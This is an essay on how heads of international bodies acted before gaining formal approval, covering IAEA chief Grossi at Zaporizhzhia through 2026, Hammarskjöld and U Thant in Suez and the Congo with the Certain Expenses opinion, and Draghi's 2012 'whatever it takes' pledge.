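| Seven pillars, 2 March 2022 | No specific mandate, but he drew them from the agency's existing safety standards and security guidance | The Board deplored Russia's actions on 3 March, by 26 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, and asked him to keep monitoring Ukraine's plants |
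| Mission to Zaporizhzhia, 1 September 2022 | Ukraine's request for help and the Board's March resolution, which did not order a visit | The Board backed his efforts on 15 September, by 26 votes to 2 with 7 abstentions, and called on Russia to stop all actions at the plant |
| Staff who stayed at the plant | Agreement from Ukraine and Russia | The Board passed another resolution in November 2022, and the General Conference supported the agency's presence in September 2023 |
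| Five principles, 30 May 2023 | Talks with both governments, but no vote | Members of the Security Council spoke in favour but adopted no resolution |
| Local ceasefires for repairs, from October 2025 | Agreement from both sides each time | Reports to the Board |

The pillars had the firmest basis, because the Statute authorizes the agency to set safety standards and Grossi was mostly restating them for a situation their drafters had not imagined. The mission is a mixed case, because governments had asked him to watch over the plants but let him decide how. The staff presence best fits approval after the fact, because he announced it and carried it out before the Board and the General Conference voted to support it.

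The Security Council, where Russia holds a veto, never voted on the principles. Russia's ambassador said that they matched what his country was already doing. Ukraine's ambassador replied that the real solution was for Russian forces to leave. Both governments could therefore appear to accept the principles without changing anything at the plant, and Grossi could later remind them of the principles but not enforce them.

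The Board's votes did not give the agency access to the Zaporizhzhia plant either. Russia voted against the resolutions and stayed at the plant. Grossi needed the majority's support to show that he was acting for the agency, but he also needed the goodwill of Russia, which the majority was condemning. This may be why he preferred principles that blamed nobody. He also depended less on the Board than the Statute suggests, because he was the one person both sides would let through.

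The ceasefires have the weakest textual basis. The Assistance Convention lets the agency offer good offices "in the event of a nuclear accident or radiological emergency", and a power cut at a plant with intact reactors is arguably neither. An implied power would cover such a case. The question has hardly mattered in practice, because the two states whose rights were at stake agreed to each ceasefire. Grossi told the Board about the seventh on 7 September 2026, when it was already in force, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

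### The plant in December 2026

The reactors at Zaporizhzhia produce no electricity, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need power. A long loss of power caused the Fukushima accident. Operators at Zaporizhzhia would have much longer to react to a power loss, because all six units are in cold shutdown and their fuel gives off far less heat than fuel in reactors that were running hours earlier.

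At 05:28 on 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only remaining outside power line, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that this was the 28th time in the war that the plant had to rely on diesel generators. Four of the 19 generators started automatically, and staff later shut down two of them to save fuel. They turned off the site's heating and all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, leaving only the cooling pumps for two spent fuel pools running. Coolant temperatures were normal but rising, so staff would have to restart the other pumps from time to time.

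These blackouts have become much more frequent. A loss of power on 6 December 2025 was the eleventh of the war, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Ki áll a zaporizzsjai támadások mögött?* (2025), so 17 more followed in less than a year. The second most recent, on 8 November, lasted more than twelve hours, according to UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. In mid-November, regulators from 38 countries warned that Russian strikes on Ukraine's grid were raising the risk of a nuclear accident over the winter.

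The ceasefires have allowed repairs, but fighting has undone some of them. The September truce let crews clear mines and restore power after an 18-day outage (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). Crews had repaired the plant's main power line in June after months of negotiation, but damage to a substation 100 kilometres away kept the line out of use (World Nuclear News, *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA*, 2026). Fighting also destroyed a backup transformer that crews had repaired during an earlier truce, and Grossi said he was "disappointed".

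By the end of November he was seeking a ninth ceasefire. The head of Russia's state nuclear corporation proposed that it start on 5 December, but Ukraine had not replied by 1 December, according to *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026). On 26 November the agency had estimated that the plant had enough diesel for "more than ten days", or until at least 6 December. The Russian newspaper AiF (2026) reported that the plant's Russian-installed management said on 2 December that no diesel had arrived for a long time and that Ukrainian shelling made deliveries almost impossible.

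The agency's diesel estimate is a small example of the information governments asked for in 2011. It showed how long the plant could last on diesel, and it did not come only from the party in charge of the site. The observers make such estimates more credible because they can see which generators are running, but they work there on Russian terms. The plant's press office said in November that the agency decides who visits and when "in coordination with Russia", according to the Iranian outlet Javan Online (2026). Teams change roughly every two months if the route is safe, and the 37th was due by 18 November. A Russian diplomat thought it unlikely that Grossi himself would visit before the end of the year.

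### A Director General running for higher office

Grossi was still Director General at the start of December 2026, in a second four-year term that runs to December 2027. He was also a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General on 1 January. A candidate needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026) reported on 20 November that he came second in an informal poll, with eight votes in favour and six against. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* reported that ten days later he had seven in favour and eight against. Three permanent members opposed him both times. If he won, the Board would have to appoint a new Director General, with the General Conference's approval, while the agency was still brokering truces.

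The candidacy creates a conflict of interest. The Statute bars the Director General from taking instructions from any government, yet he was asking Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France for their support while he negotiated with Russia over an occupied power station. There is no public evidence that this changed what he did at Zaporizhzhia. His most disputed practice, refusing to say which side attacked the plant, began in 2022, well before he became a candidate.

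### Who may name the attacker

Both Russia and Ukraine have criticized Grossi for this refusal, and he has given two different reasons for it. In December 2025 he said the agency could name those responsible if it carried out an independent forensic investigation of the site and the debris, but it had no opportunity to do so. According to Magyar Hírlap, he noted that someone may have moved or altered the evidence after 24 or 30 hours. In November 2026, according to Javan Online, he said the agency could not assign blame because its mandate is technical. Faster access and better forensic equipment would remove the first obstacle, but only member states could change the mandate.

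The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) faced the same question in Syria. In April 2014 its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of chlorine attacks. He relied on his general authority to uphold the aims of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Syria agreed to receive the team. The OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council endorsed the mission in early 2015, after it had reported its first findings.

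That mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. A separate team, run jointly with the UN, named perpetrators under a Security Council mandate until Russia blocked the mandate's renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia and other opponents argued that this went beyond the Convention and intruded on the Security Council's role. Governments had let the Director-General start collecting facts on his own and approved it afterwards, but nobody seriously proposed that he start identifying perpetrators the same way.

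The vote led Syria, which had admitted the fact-finders, to refuse entry to the new investigators, who had to work largely from evidence gathered elsewhere. The IAEA's Board could give Grossi a similar mandate by majority vote, over Russia's objection, but Russia could then stop admitting his staff to the Zaporizhzhia plant.

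## The UN Secretary-General in Suez and the Congo, and the Certain Expenses opinion

Dag Hammarskjöld, UN Secretary-General from 1953 until his death in 1961, oversaw much larger deployments than the small teams of experts that the IAEA and the OPCW sent into war zones. He sent thousands of soldiers to Egypt in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. The UN's political bodies had approved both operations, but in short resolutions that left him to work out most of the terms. Many governments then refused to pay. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), an advisory opinion on the costs, treated governments' repeated approval of his acts in the Congo as ratification.

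The UN Charter gives the Secretary-General little independent authority. He is the organization's "chief administrative officer" and must carry out the functions the political bodies entrust to him. Under Article 99 he may bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping forces. Its drafters expected governments to place troops at the Council's disposal through agreements under Article 43, but no government ever concluded one.

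### A force for Suez in eleven days

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956. Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal, attacked two days later. Both could veto action by the Security Council, but not a vote to call an emergency session of the General Assembly under the "Uniting for Peace" procedure. The Council therefore called one on 31 October, by 7 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions.

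On 4 November the Assembly took up a Canadian proposal and gave Hammarskjöld 48 hours to submit a plan for a force to "secure and supervise the cessation of hostilities". He delivered a first report the same day. The Assembly created a UN command on 5 November, received his second report on 6 November and approved its main principles on 7 November. The first soldiers reached Egypt on 15 November.

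Hammarskjöld's reports set most of the terms for the force. The permanent members of the Security Council would send no troops. The force would enter Egypt only with Egypt's consent, and it would be "more than an observers' corps" but would not control territory. Countries that sent units would provisionally pay for those units' salaries and equipment, and the UN would meet the other costs outside its normal budget. The Assembly accepted his definition of the force's functions without a dissenting vote and let him issue the regulations it needed. It also set up an advisory committee of seven states, which could have the Assembly convened if an urgent matter arose.

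In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Koretsky* (1962), the Soviet judge complained that the Secretary-General, not member states, had made the recommendations. The Secretary-General did write them, but governments had asked for the plan and voted on it before any troops landed. Suez was therefore a case of prior approval, on terms he had drafted. Delegates had only about a day to study the second report. The Soviet delegation abstained, saying that the force violated the Charter but that Egypt, as the victim, had been compelled to accept it.

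### Brief mandates in the Congo

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgium had sent in troops without the new government's permission, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga had declared independence. The Congolese government asked the UN for military help. Hammarskjöld used Article 99 to call the Security Council together, and on 14 July it authorized him "to take the necessary steps", in consultation with that government, to provide military assistance.

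The Council did not say how many soldiers to send, which countries should provide them or when they could shoot, so Hammarskjöld decided. On 18 July he told the Council which governments he had asked for help, and by then some 3,500 troops had arrived. He placed them under his exclusive command, subject to the Council's control. The force eventually grew to almost 20,000.

On 9 August the Council said the force must not intervene in any internal conflict or influence its outcome. This was hard to obey, because whatever thousands of soldiers did or did not do helped one side. Hammarskjöld took the rule to mean UN troops could enter Katanga but could not help the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, subdue it. Lumumba rejected that reading.

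On 5 September President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba, who claimed to dismiss Kasavubu in return. Andrew Cordier, Hammarskjöld's representative in the capital, closed the airports and the radio station to prevent violence. The closures hurt Lumumba more, since he could not fly in loyal troops or broadcast to the public, while Kasavubu could use the radio station in Brazzaville, across the river. No UN resolution specified what Cordier should do when the president and the prime minister each claimed to have removed the other.

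The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the Security Council, then turned against Hammarskjöld and proposed replacing his office with a panel of three. The Council deadlocked in mid-September and called the Assembly into emergency session. On 20 September the Assembly supported the Council's earlier resolutions without a dissenting vote, and Hammarskjöld kept his authority.

### Force in Katanga

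The Council first mentioned force in February 1961, after news that Lumumba had been murdered in Katanga. It urged the UN to prevent civil war by all appropriate measures, including "the use of force, if necessary, in the last resort". In a separate paragraph, which did not mention force, it urged the removal of Belgian and other foreign soldiers, political advisers and mercenaries.

On 28 August 1961 UN troops rounded up many of the foreign officers serving in Katanga's army and met little resistance. On 13 September they seized key buildings in Élisabethville, the provincial capital, and tried to arrest Katangese ministers. Conor Cruise O'Brien, the UN's representative there, wrongly announced that the secession was over. Katangese forces fought back for a week, and a company of Irish UN soldiers surrendered after running short of water and ammunition.

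How much of this Hammarskjöld had approved is still disputed. O'Brien believed his instructions had the Secretary-General's authority, while others close to Hammarskjöld said he had not agreed to an operation on that scale. Hammarskjöld was killed when his plane crashed on the night of 17 September, as he was flying to Northern Rhodesia to negotiate a ceasefire with Katanga's leader, Moïse Tshombe.

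On 24 November, the Security Council addressed the gap in its February resolution by authorizing the new Acting Secretary-General, U Thant of Burma, to use "the requisite measure of force, if necessary" to detain or deport foreign soldiers and mercenaries. Britain and France abstained, and nobody voted against. The new resolution gave clear authority for later operations but did not expressly approve the September fighting. The need for a new resolution lends some support to those who thought the earlier mandate had been too weak.

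### Who had to pay

Article 17(2) of the Charter requires members to bear "the expenses of the Organization" as the General Assembly apportions them. The Assembly apportioned $48.5 million for the Congo operation's first five and a half months. It then appropriated $100 million for the first ten months of 1961, more than the UN's whole regular budget for that year.

Governments disagreed about the principle as well as the amounts. Some wanted to apply the normal scale of contributions. Others wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to pay more, or wanted the states whose conduct had made the operations necessary to pay (Britain, France and Israel for Suez, Belgium for the Congo). The Soviet Union argued that Article 17 did not cover military operations and that only the Security Council could arrange to pay for them.

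Many governments did not pay their share. Winiarski (1962), the Court's Polish president, cited UN accounts from the end of 1961 in *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski*. For the Congo operation's 1960 costs, 35 states had paid and 64 had not. For January to October 1961, 21 had paid and 78 had not.

In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the spending it had authorized for the two operations counted as "expenses of the Organization". France proposed an amendment asking the Court to consider first whether the Assembly had decided on the spending in conformity with the Charter. The Assembly rejected the amendment, but the judges said they could still consider the question.

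### What counts as an expense

The International Court of Justice first noted that the text of Article 17 does not limit "budget" or "expenses" to administrative costs such as salaries and buildings. The drafters could have written such a limit, since the same article refers to the "administrative budgets" of the UN's specialized agencies. The Assembly's practice supported the same reading, including its authorization every year since 1947 for the Secretary-General to meet unforeseen spending on peace and security.

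The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for peace and security, which the judges read as leaving a role for the General Assembly. Only the Council can order coercive action against a state, but the Assembly can recommend peacekeeping operations and organize them with the consent of the states concerned. The judges also rejected the argument that Article 43 was the only way to pay for military operations, partly because it would have left the Council powerless in any emergency that arose before governments had concluded agreements under that article.

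The judges decided whether a payment was an expense of the UN by looking at its purpose. Money spent for something outside the UN's purposes could not qualify. But if the organization took action appropriate for fulfilling one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires the Organization", so anyone challenging the action had to show that it exceeded the UN's powers.

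This test is easy to meet, since the UN's purposes include maintaining peace, solving economic and social problems and encouraging respect for human rights. The Court acknowledged that these purposes were broad but said they were not unlimited. It gave no example of an act that would fall outside them.

### The wrong organ and the outside supplier

An act can be within an organization's powers even if the wrong part of the organization carried it out. Suppose the UN may send a peacekeeping force, but only the Security Council may create one. If the General Assembly created one instead, the act would be irregular within the UN, but the UN itself would not have exceeded its powers. The Court said that such an irregularity "would not necessarily mean" that the cost was not an expense of the organization.

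The Court supported this with a rule, found in both national and international law, that an agent's unauthorized act can bind the body it represents in dealings with third parties. An airline that flew soldiers to the Congo for the Secretary-General could not be expected to investigate which organ should have approved the flight. The Court added that when the Secretary-General takes on obligations under the authority of the Council or the Assembly, the Assembly "has no alternative but to honour these engagements".

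The British judge Fitzmaurice (1962), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, agreed with the result but warned against taking this argument too far. Protecting an airline is a good reason for the UN to pay the airline's bill, but it does not settle whether each member must contribute, which is a question between the members and the organization. If governments gave a function exclusively to one organ, they presumably cared about that organ's membership. The majority relied on the argument only incidentally, because it had already found that the Assembly could act.

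The judges explained the presumption of validity partly by noting that no court could routinely review UN acts. Governments had rejected proposals to give the International Court the final say on the Charter's meaning when they drafted it in 1945, and the Court could only advise the Assembly. Each UN organ therefore had to determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least". EU courts, by contrast, could later give binding judgments on the European Central Bank's acts.

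Fitzmaurice accepted a strong presumption that spending was valid if the Assembly had followed its procedures and approved it by a two-thirds majority, but he thought a state could rebut that presumption. Otherwise, he wrote, "merely by deciding to spend money, the Assembly could, in practice, do almost anything". He believed that members kept a right, as a last resort, to refuse payment.

### Approval that amounts to ratification

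The Suez force was easier to assess than the Congo force. Egypt had consented to it, and the Assembly had defined its functions without a dissenting vote. The judges found that it was not an enforcement action reserved for the Security Council, and that the Assembly had treated its costs as UN expenses year after year, despite complaints.

Critics of the Congo operation objected partly to Hammarskjöld's own role. They argued that the Charter left it to the Security Council to choose which states took part in a military operation, and that he had chosen them himself. The Court answered by reviewing what the political bodies did after he reported to them. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante* (1962), which examines how the permanent members voted, is the source for most of the abstentions in the table.

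| Date | What the political body did | Permanent members of the Council that abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1960 | Council authorized military assistance | Britain, China, France |
| 22 July 1960 | Council commended the Secretary-General's "prompt action" | None |
| 9 August 1960 | Council confirmed his authority | France |
| 20 September 1960 | Assembly supported the Council's three resolutions | Not applicable |
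| 21 February 1961 | Council reaffirmed the earlier resolutions | France, Soviet Union |
| 24 November 1961 | Council renewed his authority to continue | Britain, France |

The judges called this a record of "reiterated consideration, confirmation, approval and ratification" of the Secretary-General's actions. Given that record, they found it impossible to conclude that the operation had usurped the Council's powers. The Charter also allowed the Council to entrust functions to him. The judges did not say which Charter article the operation rested on and thought they did not need to.

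This strongly supports approval after the fact, but only within limits. Hammarskjöld already had a mandate to take "the necessary steps", and choosing the contributing countries was a plausible part of it. He reported within four days, and the Council endorsed his actions four days later. The Court did not say that later votes could cure an act that no UN organ had the power to perform.

The Court also did not examine the September fighting in Katanga. It said only that UN troops had no authority to take military action against any state, and Katanga was not a recognized state. Koretsky thought this unreal, writing that the soldiers had gone to the Congo "not to persuade or to parade, but to carry out military operations".

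### Five dissents

The Court held, by nine votes to five, that the spending on both operations counted as expenses of the organization. Two of the dissenters objected to the question itself. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* (1962) said that the Assembly had not put it precisely enough for the Court to answer, and *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* (1962) also said that the law prevented the Court from giving the opinion requested.

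Winiarski made the best case against the majority's reasoning. He argued that a good purpose does not make an act lawful. The Charter's drafters had carefully divided powers among the organs, and they preferred to give up some useful actions rather than upset that balance. They also distinguished decisions, which bind every member, from recommendations, which bind only those who accept them. If the resolutions that created the two operations were only recommendations, he could not see how a state that had rejected one could owe a share of that operation's cost.

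The majority's partial answer was that the Assembly makes binding decisions when it approves a budget and apportions expenses, including the cost of activities that no state has to join. A country can owe its share of the cost of a UN health programme without taking part in it. This answers the objection about recommendations better than the one about purposes, because an organ that can charge all members for anything that serves a broad aim has few limits on its spending.

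Winiarski also defended the members that did not pay. No tribunal could declare a UN resolution void, so a loyal member that thought one unlawful might have no effective way to protest other than withholding payment.

Koretsky disputed the ratification itself. The Court had stressed that most of the votes drew no opposition, but he thought that states often abstained because they were unwilling either to take part or to stand in the way. When the Soviet Union abstained in February 1961, its delegate objected to letting the Secretary-General carry out the resolution. By June 1962 more than thirty states that had abstained on financing the Congo operation had not paid for it, which Koretsky called "a peculiar voting by non-payment".

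Bustamante also dissented, but his opinion weakens part of that argument. No permanent member that abstained had claimed its abstention was a veto, and Britain and China had voted for later resolutions after abstaining on the first. He thought the later resolutions ratified the earlier ones. Koretsky's point still matters for the Secretary-General's own choices, because a government can let an operation continue without endorsing how he runs it.

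Bustamante also had an unusual theory of why the Assembly could act over Suez. He argued that the Council could not do its job because two permanent members were parties to the conflict, and that it had in effect handed its mandate back to the membership as a whole. But he thought this justification lapsed once Britain and France had agreed to withdraw, because the Council could then function again and should have taken over. The majority read the Charter as giving the Assembly its own standing power to organize peacekeeping, so the Assembly's authority did not depend on how long the emergency lasted.

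### Acceptance without payment

During the Assembly's debate on the opinion, one delegate pointed out that four of the nine judges in the majority had stated individual reservations, which he thought left it with less authority than its sponsors had hoped for. The Assembly accepted the opinion on 19 December 1962 by 76 votes to 17, with 8 abstentions.

The Soviet Union still refused to pay for either operation, and France refused to pay for the Congo operation. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions "shall have no vote" in the Assembly. Western governments tried to suspend both countries' votes under this article, as *The Changing United Nations Constitutionalism* recounts. The Soviet Union indicated that it might leave the UN if they succeeded.

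Delegates avoided a confrontation during the session that began in December 1964 by holding almost no votes and settling what they could by consensus. In August 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce Article 19 over these debts and reserved the right to withhold its own contributions in future. The Secretary-General could not make two permanent members pay, even with the Court's opinion and a large majority of the Assembly behind him.

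The shortage of money constrained the Secretary-General more than the legal challenge had. In 1962 the Netherlands and Indonesia split the cost of a UN force in western New Guinea, and in 1964 the UN sent troops to Cyprus funded by voluntary contributions. Because he needed to find funding before he could send troops, the Secretary-General had less freedom than Hammarskjöld had in July 1960, even though the Court had upheld Hammarskjöld's actions.

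### When the Court did find a breach

Two years before its opinion on the UN's expenses, the Court had ruled against a political body, the assembly of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (now the International Maritime Organization). The organization's founding convention required at least eight of the fourteen states on its safety committee to be "the largest ship-owning nations". In January 1959 the assembly left Liberia and Panama off the committee, although both were among the eight members with the most registered tonnage.

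Several traditional shipping countries defended the vote, arguing that the power to elect gave the assembly some discretion and that much of the Liberian and Panamanian fleet really belonged to foreigners who used those flags for convenience. The International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five, in *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), that the committee was not validly constituted, because the assembly had to elect the largest shipping nations as measured by registered tonnage.

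The maritime convention set a number and a standard that anyone could check against a shipping register, so a general appeal to maritime safety could not change Liberia's status as a large shipping nation. In the UN case, the judges had to interpret words such as "action" and "expenses" across a long treaty, and they could point to years of practice. Governments that want a limit on emergency powers to hold up before a sympathetic court would do better to write one that can be checked against facts than to rely on a statement of purposes.

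Even in this case, the maritime assembly ratified the committee's work. In 1961 it dissolved the committee and elected another in line with the Court's opinion, which had upheld Liberia and Panama's argument about the committee's membership. It also adopted and confirmed the measures that the old committee had taken without them.

### The withdrawal of May 1967

The Suez force was still in Egypt ten years after it arrived, with about 3,400 soldiers along the border with Israel, in the Gaza Strip and at Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the sea route to Israel's southern port. On the evening of 16 May 1967 an Egyptian general asked the force's commander to pull UN troops back from their border posts. U Thant told Egypt's ambassador that the force could not step aside to let the two armies face each other, and that he would treat a request for partial withdrawal as a request to remove the whole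 force.

On 17 May U Thant met representatives of the countries that supplied the troops. India and Yugoslavia, which provided nearly half of them, said they would respect Egypt's wishes. Egypt formally demanded complete withdrawal on 18 May. U Thant consulted the advisory committee the Assembly created in 1956. Some of its members had doubts, but none asked to convene the Assembly, and that evening he agreed to withdraw the troops.

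Egypt announced on 22 May that it was closing the strait at Sharm el-Sheikh to Israeli ships. The Security Council did not meet on the crisis until 24 May. War began on 5 June and killed several of the UN soldiers who had not yet left.

U Thant's legal defence was strong. Hammarskjöld had told the Assembly in November 1956 that the force could not operate in a country without that country's consent, and the Assembly had endorsed the plan on that basis. The Court had relied on the same consent when it found that the force was not an enforcement action. If Egypt could not withdraw its consent, the force would have become an enforcement action, which the Assembly had no power to create.

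He also had practical reasons. The force was lightly armed, Egyptian troops had already moved up to and past some of its posts, and two of its largest contingents were leaving. Israel had never allowed UN troops on its side of the line and refused again when he suggested moving them there. A longer stay could have left a few thousand soldiers stranded between two armies.

U Thant's critics replied that Egypt's consent had come with conditions. In an agreement with Hammarskjöld in November 1956, Egypt had promised to be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the force. Hammarskjöld wrote in a private memorandum in 1957 that Egypt therefore could not properly expel the force before its task was complete, and that any disagreement about this should go to the Assembly. The memorandum became public only in June 1967. U Thant answered that it was not an official document and could not bind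 Egypt.

The more damaging criticism is of how U Thant handled the request. Egypt had first asked the UN to leave the border posts, and his all-or-nothing answer made it harder for President Gamal Abdel Nasser to settle for less than a full withdrawal. U Thant could also have called for a meeting of the Assembly or the Council before giving a final reply. Neither could have forced Egypt to keep the troops, but a few days of debate might have given other governments time to negotiate. Instead, he ended the operation without asking for a vote in the Assembly, which had created it.

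U Thant was probably right that Egypt could make the force leave, but he did not have to agree on the day of the formal demand. Waiting would have put the soldiers at some risk and might have changed nothing, but it would at least have kept the decision open while governments considered it. In the Congo, the Security Council could confirm Hammarskjöld's choices because the troops were still there for it to keep, redirect or recall. By the time the Council met in May 1967, Egyptian forces held Sharm el-Sheikh, and no vote could put the UN back without Egypt's agreement.

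Governments changed the arrangement when they next sent a UN force to Sinai, after the October 1973 war. The Security Council created that force itself and authorized it for six months at a time. Under the terms the Council approved, the Secretary-General had to refer to it any matter that might affect the force's continued functioning.

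## The ECB President's 2012 pledge and its review by the courts

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, and EU law bars its officials from taking instructions from governments. Its President chairs the Governing Council, which makes the bank's decisions. In 2012 the Council had 23 members, made up of the ECB's six-person Executive Board, including the President, and the heads of the euro area's 17 national central banks. All members sit in a personal capacity. That July, President Mario Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The Council had to approve his promise afterwards, so central bankers decided and no government had a vote.

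### The crisis of mid-2012

By the summer of 2012 many investors doubted that Spain and Italy could repay their debts, and some doubted that the euro would keep all its members. Spain's ten-year borrowing rate reached 7.6% in the week of Draghi's promise, EUobserver reported, although other euro countries had already offered up to €100 billion for its banks. The fear that a country would leave had some basis. EU officials had secretly prepared for a Greek exit that year, according to Peter Spiegel's *Inside Europe's Plan Z* (2014), and leaders in Berlin argued for months after Greece's June election over whether it should leave.

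This fear could reinforce itself. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that Spain will leave the euro within a year and repay him in a new currency worth 30% less. His expected loss is 3%, so he asks for about three percentage points of extra interest. The extra interest makes Spain's debt harder to service, which makes an exit more likely and leads other investors to ask for even higher rates.

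### What Draghi's colleagues knew

Draghi told an investment conference in London on 26 July that "within our mandate" the ECB was ready "to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "believe me, it will be enough". His remarks, published as Draghi (2012), *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, contain the argument for a bond-buying programme but do not mention one. The argument was that part of Spain's and Italy's borrowing costs reflected the risk that they would leave the euro, and if such premiums kept the ECB's interest rates from taking effect across the euro area, dealing with them was part of the ECB's job.

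Accounts differ on how much warning the Council had of Draghi's pledge. When a reporter asked about this a week later, Draghi replied that the Council had already discussed every word of his remarks and that none had surprised his colleagues (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*). But Reuters' *Inside Mario Draghi's euro rescue plan* (2012) quotes a senior ECB official as saying, "Nobody knew this was going to happen."

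Both statements may be partly true. Confidential papers on new ways to intervene in bond markets had circulated inside the ECB since June, according to Reuters. In early July the head of the Dutch central bank, Klaas Knot, asked Draghi whether he had something in mind. "Nothing concrete yet," Draghi answered. "But it needs to be big." Bloomberg Markets' *3 Words and $3 Trillion* reports that exchange and describes the plans as still half-formed after the speech. Council members probably knew that their President wanted to do something, but not that he would commit them in public that day.

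Another reporter at the August press conference recalled Draghi saying in July that the Council had not even discussed unconventional measures. Draghi did not dispute this. His response is consistent with the Council having discussed the euro's survival in general terms but not having agreed how to defend it.

### From promise to programme in six weeks

Soon after the speech, Draghi phoned Jens Weidmann, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Weidmann's response was lukewarm. The next day the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, François Hollande, issued a joint statement that they would do everything to protect the euro area. Draghi and Weidmann met on 30 July, and Weidmann made clear he would oppose any return to buying government bonds. The ECB had bought them in 2010 and 2011, and Weidmann's predecessor had resigned over the purchases.

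The Council met on 2 August and endorsed the London pledge, unanimously according to Draghi. It said only that the ECB "may undertake" bond purchases and asked its committees to work out how. "It was not a decision. It was guidance," Draghi told reporters. He also named Weidmann as the member with reservations, which broke with the Council's habit of keeping dissent anonymous and angered officials at the Bundesbank.

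In August Weidmann compared bond buying to an addictive drug, and a leading politician from Merkel's Bavarian sister party called Draghi a forger. Merkel backed Draghi in mid-August. On 6 September the Council adopted the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), with one vote against. Weidmann confirmed later that month that he had cast it.

The Council approved Draghi's promise in two steps. It accepted the general commitment within a week, and five weeks later it decided how to carry it out. Draghi had promised action that only the Council could take, but he had broken no rule by speaking, since a President may explain what the bank is ready to do, and he had bought nothing. Governments had no formal part in either step. Draghi said on 2 August that he did not plan to present the measures to heads of state, partly because "they might not even want to know".

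### The terms of the programme

Under OMT the ECB could buy a country's existing bonds from investors. The official terms, in the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), combined an open-ended commitment with conditions on its use:

- The country first had to have a programme with the euro area's rescue funds, which lend to governments in return for agreed reforms. The ECB would also seek the involvement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
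- Purchases would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run, with no limit on the amount set in advance.
- If the country defaulted, the ECB would rank equally with other creditors. Private investors had worried that it would insist on repayment first.
- The ECB would withdraw as much money from the banking system as it paid for the bonds.
- Purchases would end once they had achieved their aim, or if the country broke its reform commitments.

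The Council kept full discretion over whether to start, continue or stop. A country could therefore meet every condition and still receive nothing.

Draghi explained the reasoning at the press conference on 6 September (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*). He said that parts of the euro area were stuck in a "bad equilibrium", in which expectations of disaster were bringing the disaster closer, and that a central bank could break those expectations. But the countries had reached that position through policy mistakes. If the ECB bought bonds without conditions or action by governments, he argued, the purchases would not work and the bank would lose its independence. According to Reuters, some Council members also feared that governments would take the help and put off reforms. In 2011, Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi had dropped promised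 reforms within days of the ECB buying Italian bonds.

The conditions also required the other euro countries to approve a rescue-fund programme before the ECB could buy a country's bonds. Their governments had not voted on Draghi's pledge, but they could block its use for a particular country.

### Why it worked without a purchase

Investors who believed that the ECB would buy Spanish bonds without limit had less reason to sell them. In the example above, if the promise reduces the perceived chance of a Spanish exit from 10% to 2%, the extra interest falls from 3 percentage points to 0.6. Spain can then service its debt more easily, which further reduces the chance of an exit. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in much the same way, because savers who trust the guarantee leave their money in the bank. By August 2014, no country had asked to use OMT.

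Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, estimated the effect on borrowing costs. They looked at three announcements, on 26 July, 2 August and 6 September, and measured how far bond yields (the interest rates that market prices imply) moved on each of those days and the day after. Other news could have moved yields on the same days. To allow for this, they collected 151 kinds of economic data release and calculated how far each figure had differed from what forecasters expected. For each country they then estimated an equation of this form, using daily data from January 2007 to February 2013:

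daily change in yield = constant + effect of announcement days + effect of surprises in economic data + unexplained remainder

Together, the announcements lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points and ten-year yields by about one. The larger fall in two-year yields is consistent with a programme aimed at short-term bonds. German and French yields did not change significantly. The results hardly changed when the economists allowed for the other data, or when they lengthened the window to five days to see whether yields bounced back.

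Two of the three economists worked at the ECB, although the paper does not represent the bank's views. Their list of economic data releases does not capture political statements, such as the one Merkel and Hollande issued on 27 July, inside the two-day window for the London speech. Some of the fall may therefore reflect investors' relief that Germany would not oppose Draghi.

The economists then used a statistical model of the four economies to compare outcomes with and without the lower two-year yields. With the lower yields, output, credit and prices in Italy and Spain rose noticeably over three years. The economists assumed that yields would stay two percentage points lower throughout, so these results describe a scenario and are weaker evidence than the yield estimates.

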